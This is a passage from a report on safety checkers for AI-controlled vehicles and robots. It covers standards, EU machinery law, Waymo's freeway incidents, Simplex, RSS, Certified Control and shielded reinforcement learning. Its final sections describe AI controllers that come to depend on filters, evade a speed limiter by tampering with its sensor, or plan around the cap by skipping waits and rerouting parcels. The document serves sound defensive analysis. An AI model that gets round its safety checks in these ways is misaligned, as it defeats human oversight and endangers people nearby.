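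ISO 26262 grades each hazard from A to D, with D the strictest, and lets engineers divide a requirement between independent components, which is called decomposition. Lindland describes an even split for highly automated cars, in which two complete paths from the sensors to the steering and brakes each meet level B instead of one path meeting D. The two paths must not share a common cause of failure, and the hardware diagnostics still have to meet level D. An even split doesn't suit an AI controller and a limiter, because the AI controller would have to reach level B. The standard also permits an uneven split, in which the limiter carries the full requirement and the AI controller needs only ordinary quality management. The uneven split works only for excess speed, because that is the only hazard the limiter covers.

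Neither standard was written with large neural networks in mind. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469, covers three relationships between AI and safety functions. One is a safety function without AI that protects people from AI-controlled equipment, which describes a speed limiter. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out, so a maker can't be certified as complying with it in the usual sense.

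A successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which will contain them, became a registered project in May 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which has examples of how to apply them, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires the maker to present a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The limiter would support only the part of the argument about excess speed.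 The standard sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable level of risk, so an assessor can use it to find gaps in the argument but has to get the acceptable breach rate elsewhere, such as from a regulator.

### European machinery law from January 2027

Some of this will be law in the European Union from January 20, 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery starts to apply and replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation covers warehouse robots and robot arms, but not cars and other vehicles that come under the EU's rules for approving road vehicles. It probably covers delivery robots too, unless they count as road vehicles.

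Several of its requirements match the tests above. Faults in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the maker must supply any special equipment they need. A self-propelled machine must be able to slow down and stop safely at every speed and on every slope the maker allows. If the power supply fails, the protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command.

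Other requirements apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour," meaning behavior that can change through learning. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The maker's risk assessment must cover behavior changes that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. An AI controller that could raise its own speed cap would break that rule.

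The regulation requires less than the malicious-doer test. Control systems have to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties," but a machine's own AI controller isn't clearly a third party, so an assessor who wants protection against the controller has to ask for it.

By law, an outside body must assess self-evolving machine learning that performs a safety function before the machine goes on sale. If a unit of ordinary logic performs the safety function, a maker that has followed a suitable European standard can do the assessment instead, according to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

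This gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of the limiter, but they may still need the outside assessment. A mobile machine that drives itself must stay in an enclosed zone, have devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. A delivery robot can't work in an enclosed zone, so it needs the detection devices. If it relies on a neural network to detect people, that network performs a safety function, however good the speed limiter is.

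Whether such a network is "self-evolving" is less clear, since most stop learning before the machine goes on sale. The testing company Intertek argues in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that even a model trained in advance may qualify if it adapts during operation. The European Commission is preparing an official guide, which won't be legally binding. Its machinery experts approved the first chapters in November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and control systems. But in October the editors still hadn't agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

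### The gap until 2028

The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, such as risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. A July 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus instead requires the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the machinery regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, and that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

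Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. The AI fails to recognize a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that would show why. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

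The machinery regulation covers part of this. From January 2027, self-evolving machines must be able to record how their safety software reached its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the record is only for the maker to prove compliance when a national authority asks for it, so this rule would give the driver in the example no right to see it.

The UK government follows these rules because they apply in Northern Ireland. It expects few machines to count as high-risk for now, according to the Department for the Economy. Using AI only to make a machine faster or more convenient doesn't make it high-risk. A robot's driving software could therefore be exempt from the new requirements if the maker shows that other components perform every safety function. The assessor would then have to examine those components more closely, starting with whether the AI controller can interfere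 with them.

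## What a speed cap cannot prevent, and what wider checkers add

A delivery robot whose limiter passes every test in the previous section can still hurt someone at 10 mph. Suppose it is passing a pedestrian one meter away when its AI controller steers toward her. On a turn of 5 m radius, the robot reaches her in 0.7 seconds without exceeding its speed limit. A robot can also do harm while standing still, such as by blocking an ambulance, and a speed limiter cannot prevent that.

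A checker needs more information than the machine's speed to catch such errors. Engineers have designed several wider checkers, which differ mainly in how much information they need about the surroundings.

### Waymo's freeway incidents

On November 5, 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and a video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

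On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. By the end of the month it had recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo says these caused no collisions or injuries. As a remedy, it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. A second recall, issued the same day, covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand.

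Waymo had tried to fix the construction problem before. It paused freeway rides in May and issued a recall in June, after its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into work zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The recall covered more than 3,800 cars that might enter closed zones "at speed" (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, and the DMV concluded in November that the earlier corrections had not solved the problem.

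A speed cap would hardly have helped. A car that uses freeways needs a cap of about 65 mph, and it can enter a closed lane at any speed below that. A limiter with a lower limit for work zones would first have to recognize the closure, which Waymo's cars had failed to do, and crews often set out cones a few hours before they start work.

The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are dangerous overall. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But that figure is an average over all kinds of driving, and road workers behind the cones could still be at risk if the cars repeatedly make this mistake.

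### Handing over before it is too late

The best-established wider checker is the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller (which may be a neural network), a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in Boeing's 777. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft, and a second one based on the older 747 keeps it within limits that engineers already understood.

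The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. The paper therefore distinguishes states that are acceptable now from what engineers call recoverable states, in which a given controller can keep the machine safe from then on.

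The switching rule follows from this. The AI controller keeps control only if, after one more of its commands, the machine will still be in a recoverable state. For a vehicle approaching a wall with a backup that simply brakes, the distance d to the wall must satisfy

d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b),

where v is the speed, T the time until the monitor's next check, a the highest acceleration the AI controller can command and b the braking the backup can rely on. The first two terms are the distance the vehicle covers before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 5 m/s, with checks every 0.1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², the monitor has to hand over when the wall is 3.9 m away. At 10 m/s it has to do so at 14 m. If the brakes take time to respond, the distance grows further.

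A speed limiter is a very simple version of the same design. Its trip point is the switching boundary, its backup controller is the brake, and it needs to measure only speed.

The rule works the same way when the main controller is a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed only the aircraft's motion, the height of the ground and a maneuver that would still work, so it could act without detecting that the pilot was unconscious.

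Some checkers change an unsafe command to the closest safe one instead of replacing the controller. If the AI controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the most that is safe is 0.5 m/s², the checker passes on 0.5 m/s². The machine then moves more smoothly than it would if control switched back and forth between the AI and a backup controller.

With either kind, engineers can change the AI controller without proving the checker correct again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the guarantee fails if the real machine departs too far from the engineers' model, for instance because its brakes are worn. They add that a checker increases confidence in the machine, but engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

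### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on two machines. The first was a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, with a small neural network as the main controller. The team described the pendulum's state x by two angles and their rates of change, and calculated a matrix P such that the backup controller should be able to recover from any state where xᵀPx is below 1. The monitor switched to the backup when xᵀPx reached 1, and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds kept the controllers from alternating rapidly.

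In one run, a push sent the pendulum toward a fall while the network was in control, and the backup brought it upright again. The slowest complete cycle took 3.98 ms of the 4 ms available. The monitor checked the pendulum's current state rather than predicting the next one, so one bad command could in principle push the pendulum past recovery between checks. The team acknowledged this risk but accepted it because its estimate of the recoverable states was cautious and the problem never occurred in the experiments.

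The second machine was a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, driving along a corridor. A lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, told the monitor how far away the nearest objects were. The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones:

| Nearest object | What the rover may do |
|---|---|
| Outside all zones | Follow the neural network's commands |
| Outer zone | Drive at up to 1.5 m/s |
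| Middle zone | Drive at up to 1 m/s |
| Inner zone | Stop until a person allows it to continue |

The team drove the rover toward a wall at close to top speed to check that the frontal zones left enough room to stop. They then threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 ms, the time between lidar scans. In a simulated attack, the team doubled the network's speed commands, normally at most 1 m/s. The zones slowed the rover near the walls, and it finished the course without needing a stop.

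These zones are more useful than one fixed cap because they let the rover go fast in open space but make it slow down near obstacles. But the experiment also shows how the safety margin in such a design can shrink. The corridor was only about two meters wide, and side zones large enough for high speed would have caused many needless stops. The team made them smaller, reasoning that the network's usual limit of 1 m/s left enough room to avoid a collision. This assumed that the AI controller would keep to that limit, and in the simulated attack it did not. The rover completed the run, but one success at 2 m/s is weak evidence that the smaller side zones are safe at that speed.

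### Checking a plan instead of trusting a backup

Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers can trust, which is easy if the backup only has to brake. It is much harder to build if the backup has to steer a car to the roadside through traffic. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan before the machine depends on it. The process repeats many times a second:

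1. The AI controller proposes its next command.
2. A backup planner, which may also be a neural network, proposes a sequence that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe, such as stopped at the roadside.
3. A decision module works out where the sequence would take the machine. If the machine would stay safe throughout and afterward, the module stores the new sequence in place of the old one. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, it keeps the old one.
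4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

The machine starts with a safe stored plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow, even if the AI controller and the backup planner are both wrong. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks flying without the decision module caused a collision. With it, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500 feet apart and moved as if around a roundabout.

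Safety now depends on the decision module and its model of the world instead of the backup controller. A module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the proof, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the AI controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a safe way out, the planner always finds one, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real components will not always meet these conditions, so the machine will sometimes carry out its backup plan when the AI's command was safe.

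Traffic makes the decision module's task much harder because a plan's safety depends on what other people do. The module will reject most plans if it allows for anything a nearby driver could physically do, but assuming that other drivers behave reasonably requires a definition of reasonable behavior.

### A rule for following another car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) offers such a definition. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out to define minimum requirements for every self-driving car and a way to verify them. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. RSS gives each road user duties, and if everyone meets them, no crash should occur.

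One of these duties is to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. The distance comes from a bad but realistic case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind takes a time t to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b, the lowest rate that its designers guarantee. If the rear car starts at speed v and the front car at speed u, the rear car needs a gap of

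d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − u²/(2B).

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose one car follows another at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10.25 m while speeding up to 21 m/s, then another 55.1 m before it stops. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap has to be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. A car at 20 m/s covers 40 m in two seconds, which matches the two-second rule that many drivers learn.

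A very small checker could run the formula, but it would need the gap and the speed of the car ahead, which a wheel sensor can't measure. If the front car is doing 15 m/s and the perception software reports 20 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 40 m when the car needs 51 m. If the software misses the front car altogether, there is no gap or speed to put into the formula.

Jackson and colleagues point out that RSS relies on the car's full perception system to locate other road users, and that cars check the RSS conditions in the last phase of planning rather than in a separate trusted component. An RSS check can therefore correct an AI that detects the car ahead but follows too closely, though not one that fails to detect the car. In the Tempe crash, a rule that took its data from Uber's software would have used that software's mistaken data about the pedestrian.

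### Making the AI show its evidence

Jackson and colleagues concluded that giving the checker its own perception wouldn't be a workable remedy in cars. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, but argue that a conventional one can't be all three. A verifiable monitor is small enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. A tolerant one doesn't brake for no reason, and a sensitive one prevents most collisions rather than just softening them.

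Their example is snow, which reflects a lidar's beams as cars do. If a simple monitor brakes whenever a few reflections come from nearby, snow will stop the car on an empty road. If it waits for many reflections, it may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle would solve the problem, but it is complex enough to need checking itself.

Certified Control, their alternative, uses the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The AI controller does the difficult work of interpreting the scene, then must give the monitor evidence, called a certificate, that its proposed action is safe. The certificate consists of readings signed by the sensor, so the AI can choose which ones to submit but can't invent any. The signature should also cover the time of each reading, because otherwise the AI could submit an old scan of a clear road.

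To drive straight ahead, the AI submits a set of lidar points with the snowflakes removed. Each point is physical evidence that the line from the lidar to that point was clear. The monitor then checks three things:

- every point is at least the car's stopping distance away;
- the points reach from one edge of the lane to the other and from bottom to top; and
- no two neighboring points are farther apart than a set spacing.

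If the AI leaves out the points from an obstacle, the pattern has a hole and the monitor rejects the certificate. The AI therefore can't hide an obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted spacing, whether it leaves the points out by mistake or on purpose.

The team tried this on a car one-tenth of full size. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, and tested it with plastic cables that stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the holes this left in the certificates and blocked the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and the team proved the monitor's code correct by hand. They also checked the geometric argument by computer for sets of up to 100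 points.

The most impressive result is the monitor's small size, which makes it nearly as simple as a speed limiter. The driving trials demonstrated the monitor on a model car but did not measure how often it errs. The car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough, so the monitor always treated it as moving at its maximum speed.

The certificate also proves less than a passenger might expect. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. If a bug prevents the AI from producing good evidence, the car stops even though the road is clear, which can be dangerous on a freeway. Because the monitor checks only for obstacles, a Waymo could also submit a valid certificate while entering a closed freeway lane that is empty for hundreds of meters.

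The designers would need another kind of certificate to show that the lane was open, and it is hard to say what sensor readings could prove that. One camera image without cones isn't enough, because the cones may have been a hundred meters back. The method also assumes that the designers can state why the AI's decision is safe, but they have no such argument when a single network turns camera images directly into steering.

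### What NVIDIA and Waymo do

Companies have started to put wider checks around their driving models, but with more complex software than these research designs. NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software combines a "safety-certified" perception and planning system with an end-to-end model, a neural network that turns sensor data into driving decisions. NVIDIA says the end-to-end system is for complex, real-world scenes, but doesn't explain on its product page which system prevails when the two disagree. An assessor would need to know, because if the end-to-end model can overrule the certified system, the certificate is little evidence of how the car will behave.

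Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an independent validation layer on board each car that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical constraints and traffic laws. The layer acts as "a hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI, so the checker in this doer/checker design is partly the same kind of technology as the doer.

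A learned checker can judge scenes that no short rule describes, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light. But nobody can test it exhaustively or prove it correct, as the Certified Control team did with 32 lines. Like the AI it checks, it has to be shown to be reliable largely through driving and simulation.

The checker and the driving model may also share errors. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the company's central model produces structured descriptions of the scene, such as objects and road layout, which make it possible to validate the model's decisions on the road. The same model also generates signals for checking the car's path. If it fails to recognize a row of cones as a lane closure, the validation layer may be working from a description in which the lane is open, which engineers would call a common-cause failure.

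Waymo described the layer in December 2025, so the cars that entered the closures in November 2026 presumably had it. Either it didn't recognize those paths as forbidden or it didn't stop the cars from taking them. The incidents are a reason not to treat the layer as equivalent to a limiter, although they don't show how many other bad paths it has blocked.

Waymo considers a layer of this kind essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end driving models fall short of the company's safety standard. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building systems closer to that design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also favor Waymo, which has a long head start. Waymo's commercial interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but the company has not published a comparison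 that would let outsiders check it.

### Robots that follow spoken instructions

The problem is harder for robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into movements. Suppose someone asks such a robot for a kitchen knife. A limiter can hold the arm to 250 mm/s, and a wider checker can keep the arm away from the person's face, but neither prevents the robot from offering the knife blade first. To catch that, the checker has to recognize the knife, distinguish the blade from the handle and recognize that the robot is handing it to someone.

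*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build such checkers. The large model would help build an explicit description of the scene, listing objects, their positions and the uncertainty about each, but would not control the robot directly. Ordinary software could then check planned actions against written constraints, and a Simplex monitor would hand control to a verified backup if the robot was about to break one. If a perception component could not identify something reliably, it would have to report "unknown" instead of a best guess.

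With an explicit description, engineers could write a rule such as "the blade points away from people" and test whether the robot follows it. But the rule still depends on the robot recognizing the blade. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and unfamiliar scenes cause errors in the description, and that better perception alone can't eliminate them. Their design is plausible, but the paper is a research agenda and doesn't test a working robot, so it gives no evidence of how many harmful actions the design would block.

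### The price of permissiveness

All these designs face the trade-off that Koopman, Kane and Black described for command overrides, in which a more permissive checker needs more knowledge and is therefore more complex. For example, the 40 m following gap assumes that the rear car can count on braking at only 4 m/s², which allows for a wet road or worn tires. On a dry road the car might manage 8 m/s², and a checker with that information could use the same formula to allow a gap of about 13 m. About three times as many cars could then use the same stretch of road, ignoring the length of the cars, and other drivers would be less likely to cut into the gap.

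To allow the shorter gap, the checker has to detect that the road is dry. This requires another sensor or an estimate from the AI's cameras, along with software to interpret it, and all of these become critical to safety. If the estimate is wrong and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the rear car will hit the front car about two seconds after the front car brakes hard, while going 39 km/h faster. With the 40 m gap, the rear car would have stopped just in time.

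| Checker | What it needs to know | What it can prevent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limiter | The machine's speed | Exceeding the cap | Every error below the cap |
| Simplex with distance zones | Speed and distance to the nearest object | Driving too fast near obstacles | Anything its distance sensor doesn't pick up |
| RSS | Position and speed of other road users | Following too closely | Road users that perception fails to detect |
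| Certified Control with lidar | Signed readings chosen by the AI | Driving into large obstacles | Thin objects, and whether the lane is open |
| Waymo's validation layer | A detailed description of the scene and the traffic laws | Paths that break the law or risk a collision | Errors it shares with the driving model |

Certified Control is a partial exception to the trade-off, because its monitor stays small while the AI does the interpreting. It works best for claims that a sensor can support directly, such as whether a space is clear. It is less suited to traffic law, which depends on what things mean, because distance measurements alone can't show what a police officer's raised hand means.

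An engineer can combine rows of the table. A delivery robot could have a learned checker for traffic rules, a lidar monitor for obstacles and a separate limiter for speed. Their order matters. If the simplest checker comes last, nearest to the motor, a fault in the learned checker can still send the robot the wrong way, but not at 40 mph. The more permissive checkers should be able to lower the speed below the limiter's cap but never raise it above the cap.

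Each layer in this arrangement can also stop the robot by mistake. If three checkers each independently cause one needless stop per 100 hours, a robot that runs ten hours a day will stop needlessly about once every three days. That is tolerable for a sidewalk robot. On a freeway, however, a needless stop can cause a crash, so makers have to get each checker's rate much lower, which leads them back to more complex perception.

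### Can anyone prove a car safe?

In 2024, an exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, centered on this trade-off. In the post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, AI risk researcher David Manheim argued that critics dismiss mathematical guarantees too quickly and that driving is a practical case for them. Engineers would start with a verified operating system kernel, add sensors with known failure rates, and then prove that the car follows driving rules such as those in RSS. The proof would show that the car behaves safely if the model behind it is right. Manheim didn't claim that anyone could prove facts about the physical world, so the title includes the qualifier "modulo assumptions."

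One objection was that roads also have pedestrians. The RSS following rule works because a car ahead can't stop faster than its brakes allow, so the car behind can leave enough distance for the hardest possible braking. But a pedestrian can step out from behind a van without warning. If this could happen 5 m ahead, the stopping-distance formula limits a car with a 0.5 s delay and braking of 8 m/s² to 21 km/h. At 2 m, the limit falls to about 10.5 km/h.

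Such figures also support the complaint that provable rules would restrict cars too much. A car that had to be safe against every possible pedestrian would drive very slowly past every row of parked cars, and few people would want to ride in it.

Manheim's conditional guarantee allows for an answer to both. The designers can assume that nobody steps out within, say, 10 m of a moving car, and prove that the car avoids everyone who keeps to that. The assumption is written down, so a regulator can dispute it or demand a more cautious one near schools. A purely learned driver has no such readable assumptions about pedestrians. But children do run out between parked cars, and if a car killed one, the proof would still be valid because its assumption did not hold. A low speed does more good than the proof against this hazard, since it reduces the harm whether or not the assumption holds.

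Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, raised the broader problem that cars drive in an open world, where they meet things their designers never thought to include. A proof covers only what is in the model. In the traffic break on Interstate 280, for example, a model that contains only lanes, cars and speeds would represent the row of patrol cars as slow traffic, and passing it on a clear path would be allowed.

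Manheim concedes in the paper's title that the guarantee never extended beyond its assumptions. The usefulness of such a guarantee is still in dispute, and it depends on how often the assumptions fail on real roads. That rate cannot be found by proof. By the formula in the first section, it takes about 300 million miles of driving without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the assumptions fail no more than once in 100 million miles.

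A proof could still make those miles more informative, because engineers would know which assumptions to watch and could record every near miss in which one failed. A speed limiter depends on far fewer assumptions, and a technician can test most of them by running the vehicle on rollers.

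## What changes when the AI adapts to the limiter

Training can adapt an AI controller's driving to the limiter, and an AI that plans toward a goal can look for ways around the limit. The earlier sections left out both possibilities by assuming that the controller would drive the same way with or without a limiter. An AI may also write the limiter's own code, which can undo the separation between the limiter and the AI.

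### Training behind a shield

Engineers often run a checker while an AI is learning, so that the machine doesn't wreck itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls such a checker a shield. It either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or, like a speed limiter that clips commands, overwrites the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe.

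Reinforcement learning makes a network more likely to repeat the actions that earned it the most reward. If the network proposes action a in situation s, the machine carries out the shield's corrected action, φ(s, a), and the network receives the reward for that action, r(s, φ(s, a)). The learning algorithm treats the correction as part of the environment, like friction.

Suppose a delivery robot earns more reward for arriving sooner, and its limiter clips every request to 20 mph. Requests for 20, 25 and 40 mph all produce the same speed and the same reward, so nothing in training discourages a request for 40. If the limiter later fails while the robot is requesting 40, the robot speeds up to 40. If the limiter instead stopped the robot for 30 seconds whenever it requested more than 20 mph, training would discourage those requests because they would delay the delivery.

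Relying on a shield does no harm while the shield works. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an AI trained behind an ideal shield, which blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones, can perform as well as the best safe policy. The proof requires the same shield to stay on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with four-legged robots in a simulated touchdown game. The robots won more often than those trained with eight other methods.

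### What happens without the filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) measured how much a simulated drone came to depend on its safety filter, another name for a shield. The drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds while staying below 2 m/s along each axis. The filter also limited its position, tilt and rotation. At each of 250 steps, the drone earned up to one point for staying close to the path.

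Some of the drones trained behind the filter, with a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. The researchers then tested every drone with the filter on and off:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
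| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

The best score came from a drone that could hardly follow the path without the filter. Making the penalty ten times larger lowered the score by only three points and, on average, removed the drone's dependence on the filter, although scores without the filter then varied widely. The penalty did not make the drone safe, because drones from every kind of training broke the limits when the filter was removed.

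This filter planned 20 steps ahead and could correct the thrust of all four rotors, so the drone's controller could rely on it for much of the flying. A plain speed limiter only caps speed, so an AI controller would gain less by relying on it, though the controller could still learn to request full torque all the time.

A drone can also come to depend on a filter when it learns by copying an expert instead of from rewards. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through narrow mazes while a filter corrected its acceleration. With the smallest training set, the drone reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights with the filter on. With the filter bypassed, it reached the goal in 78 and hit a wall in six, each time because it entered the same bend too fast. All six crashes came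 from one of three training runs. Training on the full dataset eliminated the crashes but not the dependence: the drone reached the goal 96 times with the filter and 72 times without it.

The same experiment suggests that makers may not need to train behind a filter. Drones trained on the full dataset without a filter reached their destination on 102 flights, whether or not the team added one afterwards. But with the smallest dataset, adding the filter after training cut arrivals from 90 to 60. In one case, the filter stopped a drone at a bend, where the drone kept proposing the same acceleration and the filter kept rejecting it.

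### Penalties and retraining

Whether a penalty works depends partly on what the training algorithm records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises that the part of the system that estimates future reward should learn from the action the machine carried out, not only from the unsafe one the network proposed. But if the record contains only corrected actions, the network can't learn what was wrong with the actions it proposed.

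*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of training a neural network to keep a simulated pendulum upright. In the first, a backup controller replaced each unsafe action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network learned from its own unsafe action, recorded with a large penalty, and the backup controller safely ended the run. The researchers then tested the trained networks from 1,000 starting positions. The networks trained on replacements acted unsafely in all 1,000 runs, after an average of about 15 of the 500 steps, while the penalized networks never acted unsafely. Two different learning algorithms gave the same result.

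Penalties worked less well in a video game. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake, in which a player loses by crashing. When tested without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870 of 1,000 games, while an agent trained with one won 698. Penalizing blocked moves during training raised the shield-trained agent's wins to 776 at best. The researchers suggest that this agent had trouble learning what the danger was because the penalties fell on moves that might lead to a crash later. When tested with the shield, every agent won more than 900 games.

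Another remedy is to remove the shield gradually during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), this led to far fewer violations than training without a shield, but did not prevent them all. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods and recommends penalizing the AI for corrections where possible.

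Neural Simplex adds a retraining step to the Simplex design of the previous section, so training continues after the machine has entered service. When the backup takes over, the network keeps proposing actions, but the machine doesn't carry them out. The system simulates the result of each proposal, penalizes the unsafe ones and updates the network. It returns control to the network once the machine is well clear of danger.

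Phan and colleagues tested this retraining on a simulated rover driving among obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and those takeovers produced about 71,000 updates to the network. In 1,000 test runs, the original network would have triggered a takeover 100 times and the retrained one eight times. The retrained network also reached its target more often, 970 times compared with 865. Three million extra steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because takeovers happen where the network is weak. The obstacles stayed in the same places, so the rover had an easier task than a robot on a changing street.

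Retraining on trips penalizes the network when the limiter acts, which is not quite the same as when the robot goes too fast. If the network discovers the earlier trick of braking the sensor's wheel, the robot can speed without tripping the limiter, and the training will favor that. The maker should therefore base the penalty on a speed measurement that the limiter doesn't use, and retrain the network in simulation before releasing the new version.

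A maker can check whether the AI controller depends on the limiter by running it in simulation with the limiter off and counting its requests above the cap. If it makes them constantly, every limiter failure will breach the cap, which is the worst case in the earlier hazard calculation. A higher cap also needs a new check. If the cap rises from 20 to 25 mph, a robot that has learned to request full torque everywhere will immediately start driving at 25.

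### Planning around the limit

An AI that plans toward a goal can take the speed limit into account as it does a closed road. Suppose it controls a delivery robot and its goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. It can recover the 72 seconds that the cap added to a two-mile trip in the earlier example by skipping two 36-second waits at crossings, and the limiter will not detect this.

The AI can also change its route. A shortcut through a crowded playground at 19 mph is within the cap. If the same AI also assigns parcels to a van with no limiter, it can send the urgent ones by van. It can do all this without being hostile toward people, because an AI that counts only deliveries has no reason to prefer the safer of two equally fast plans.

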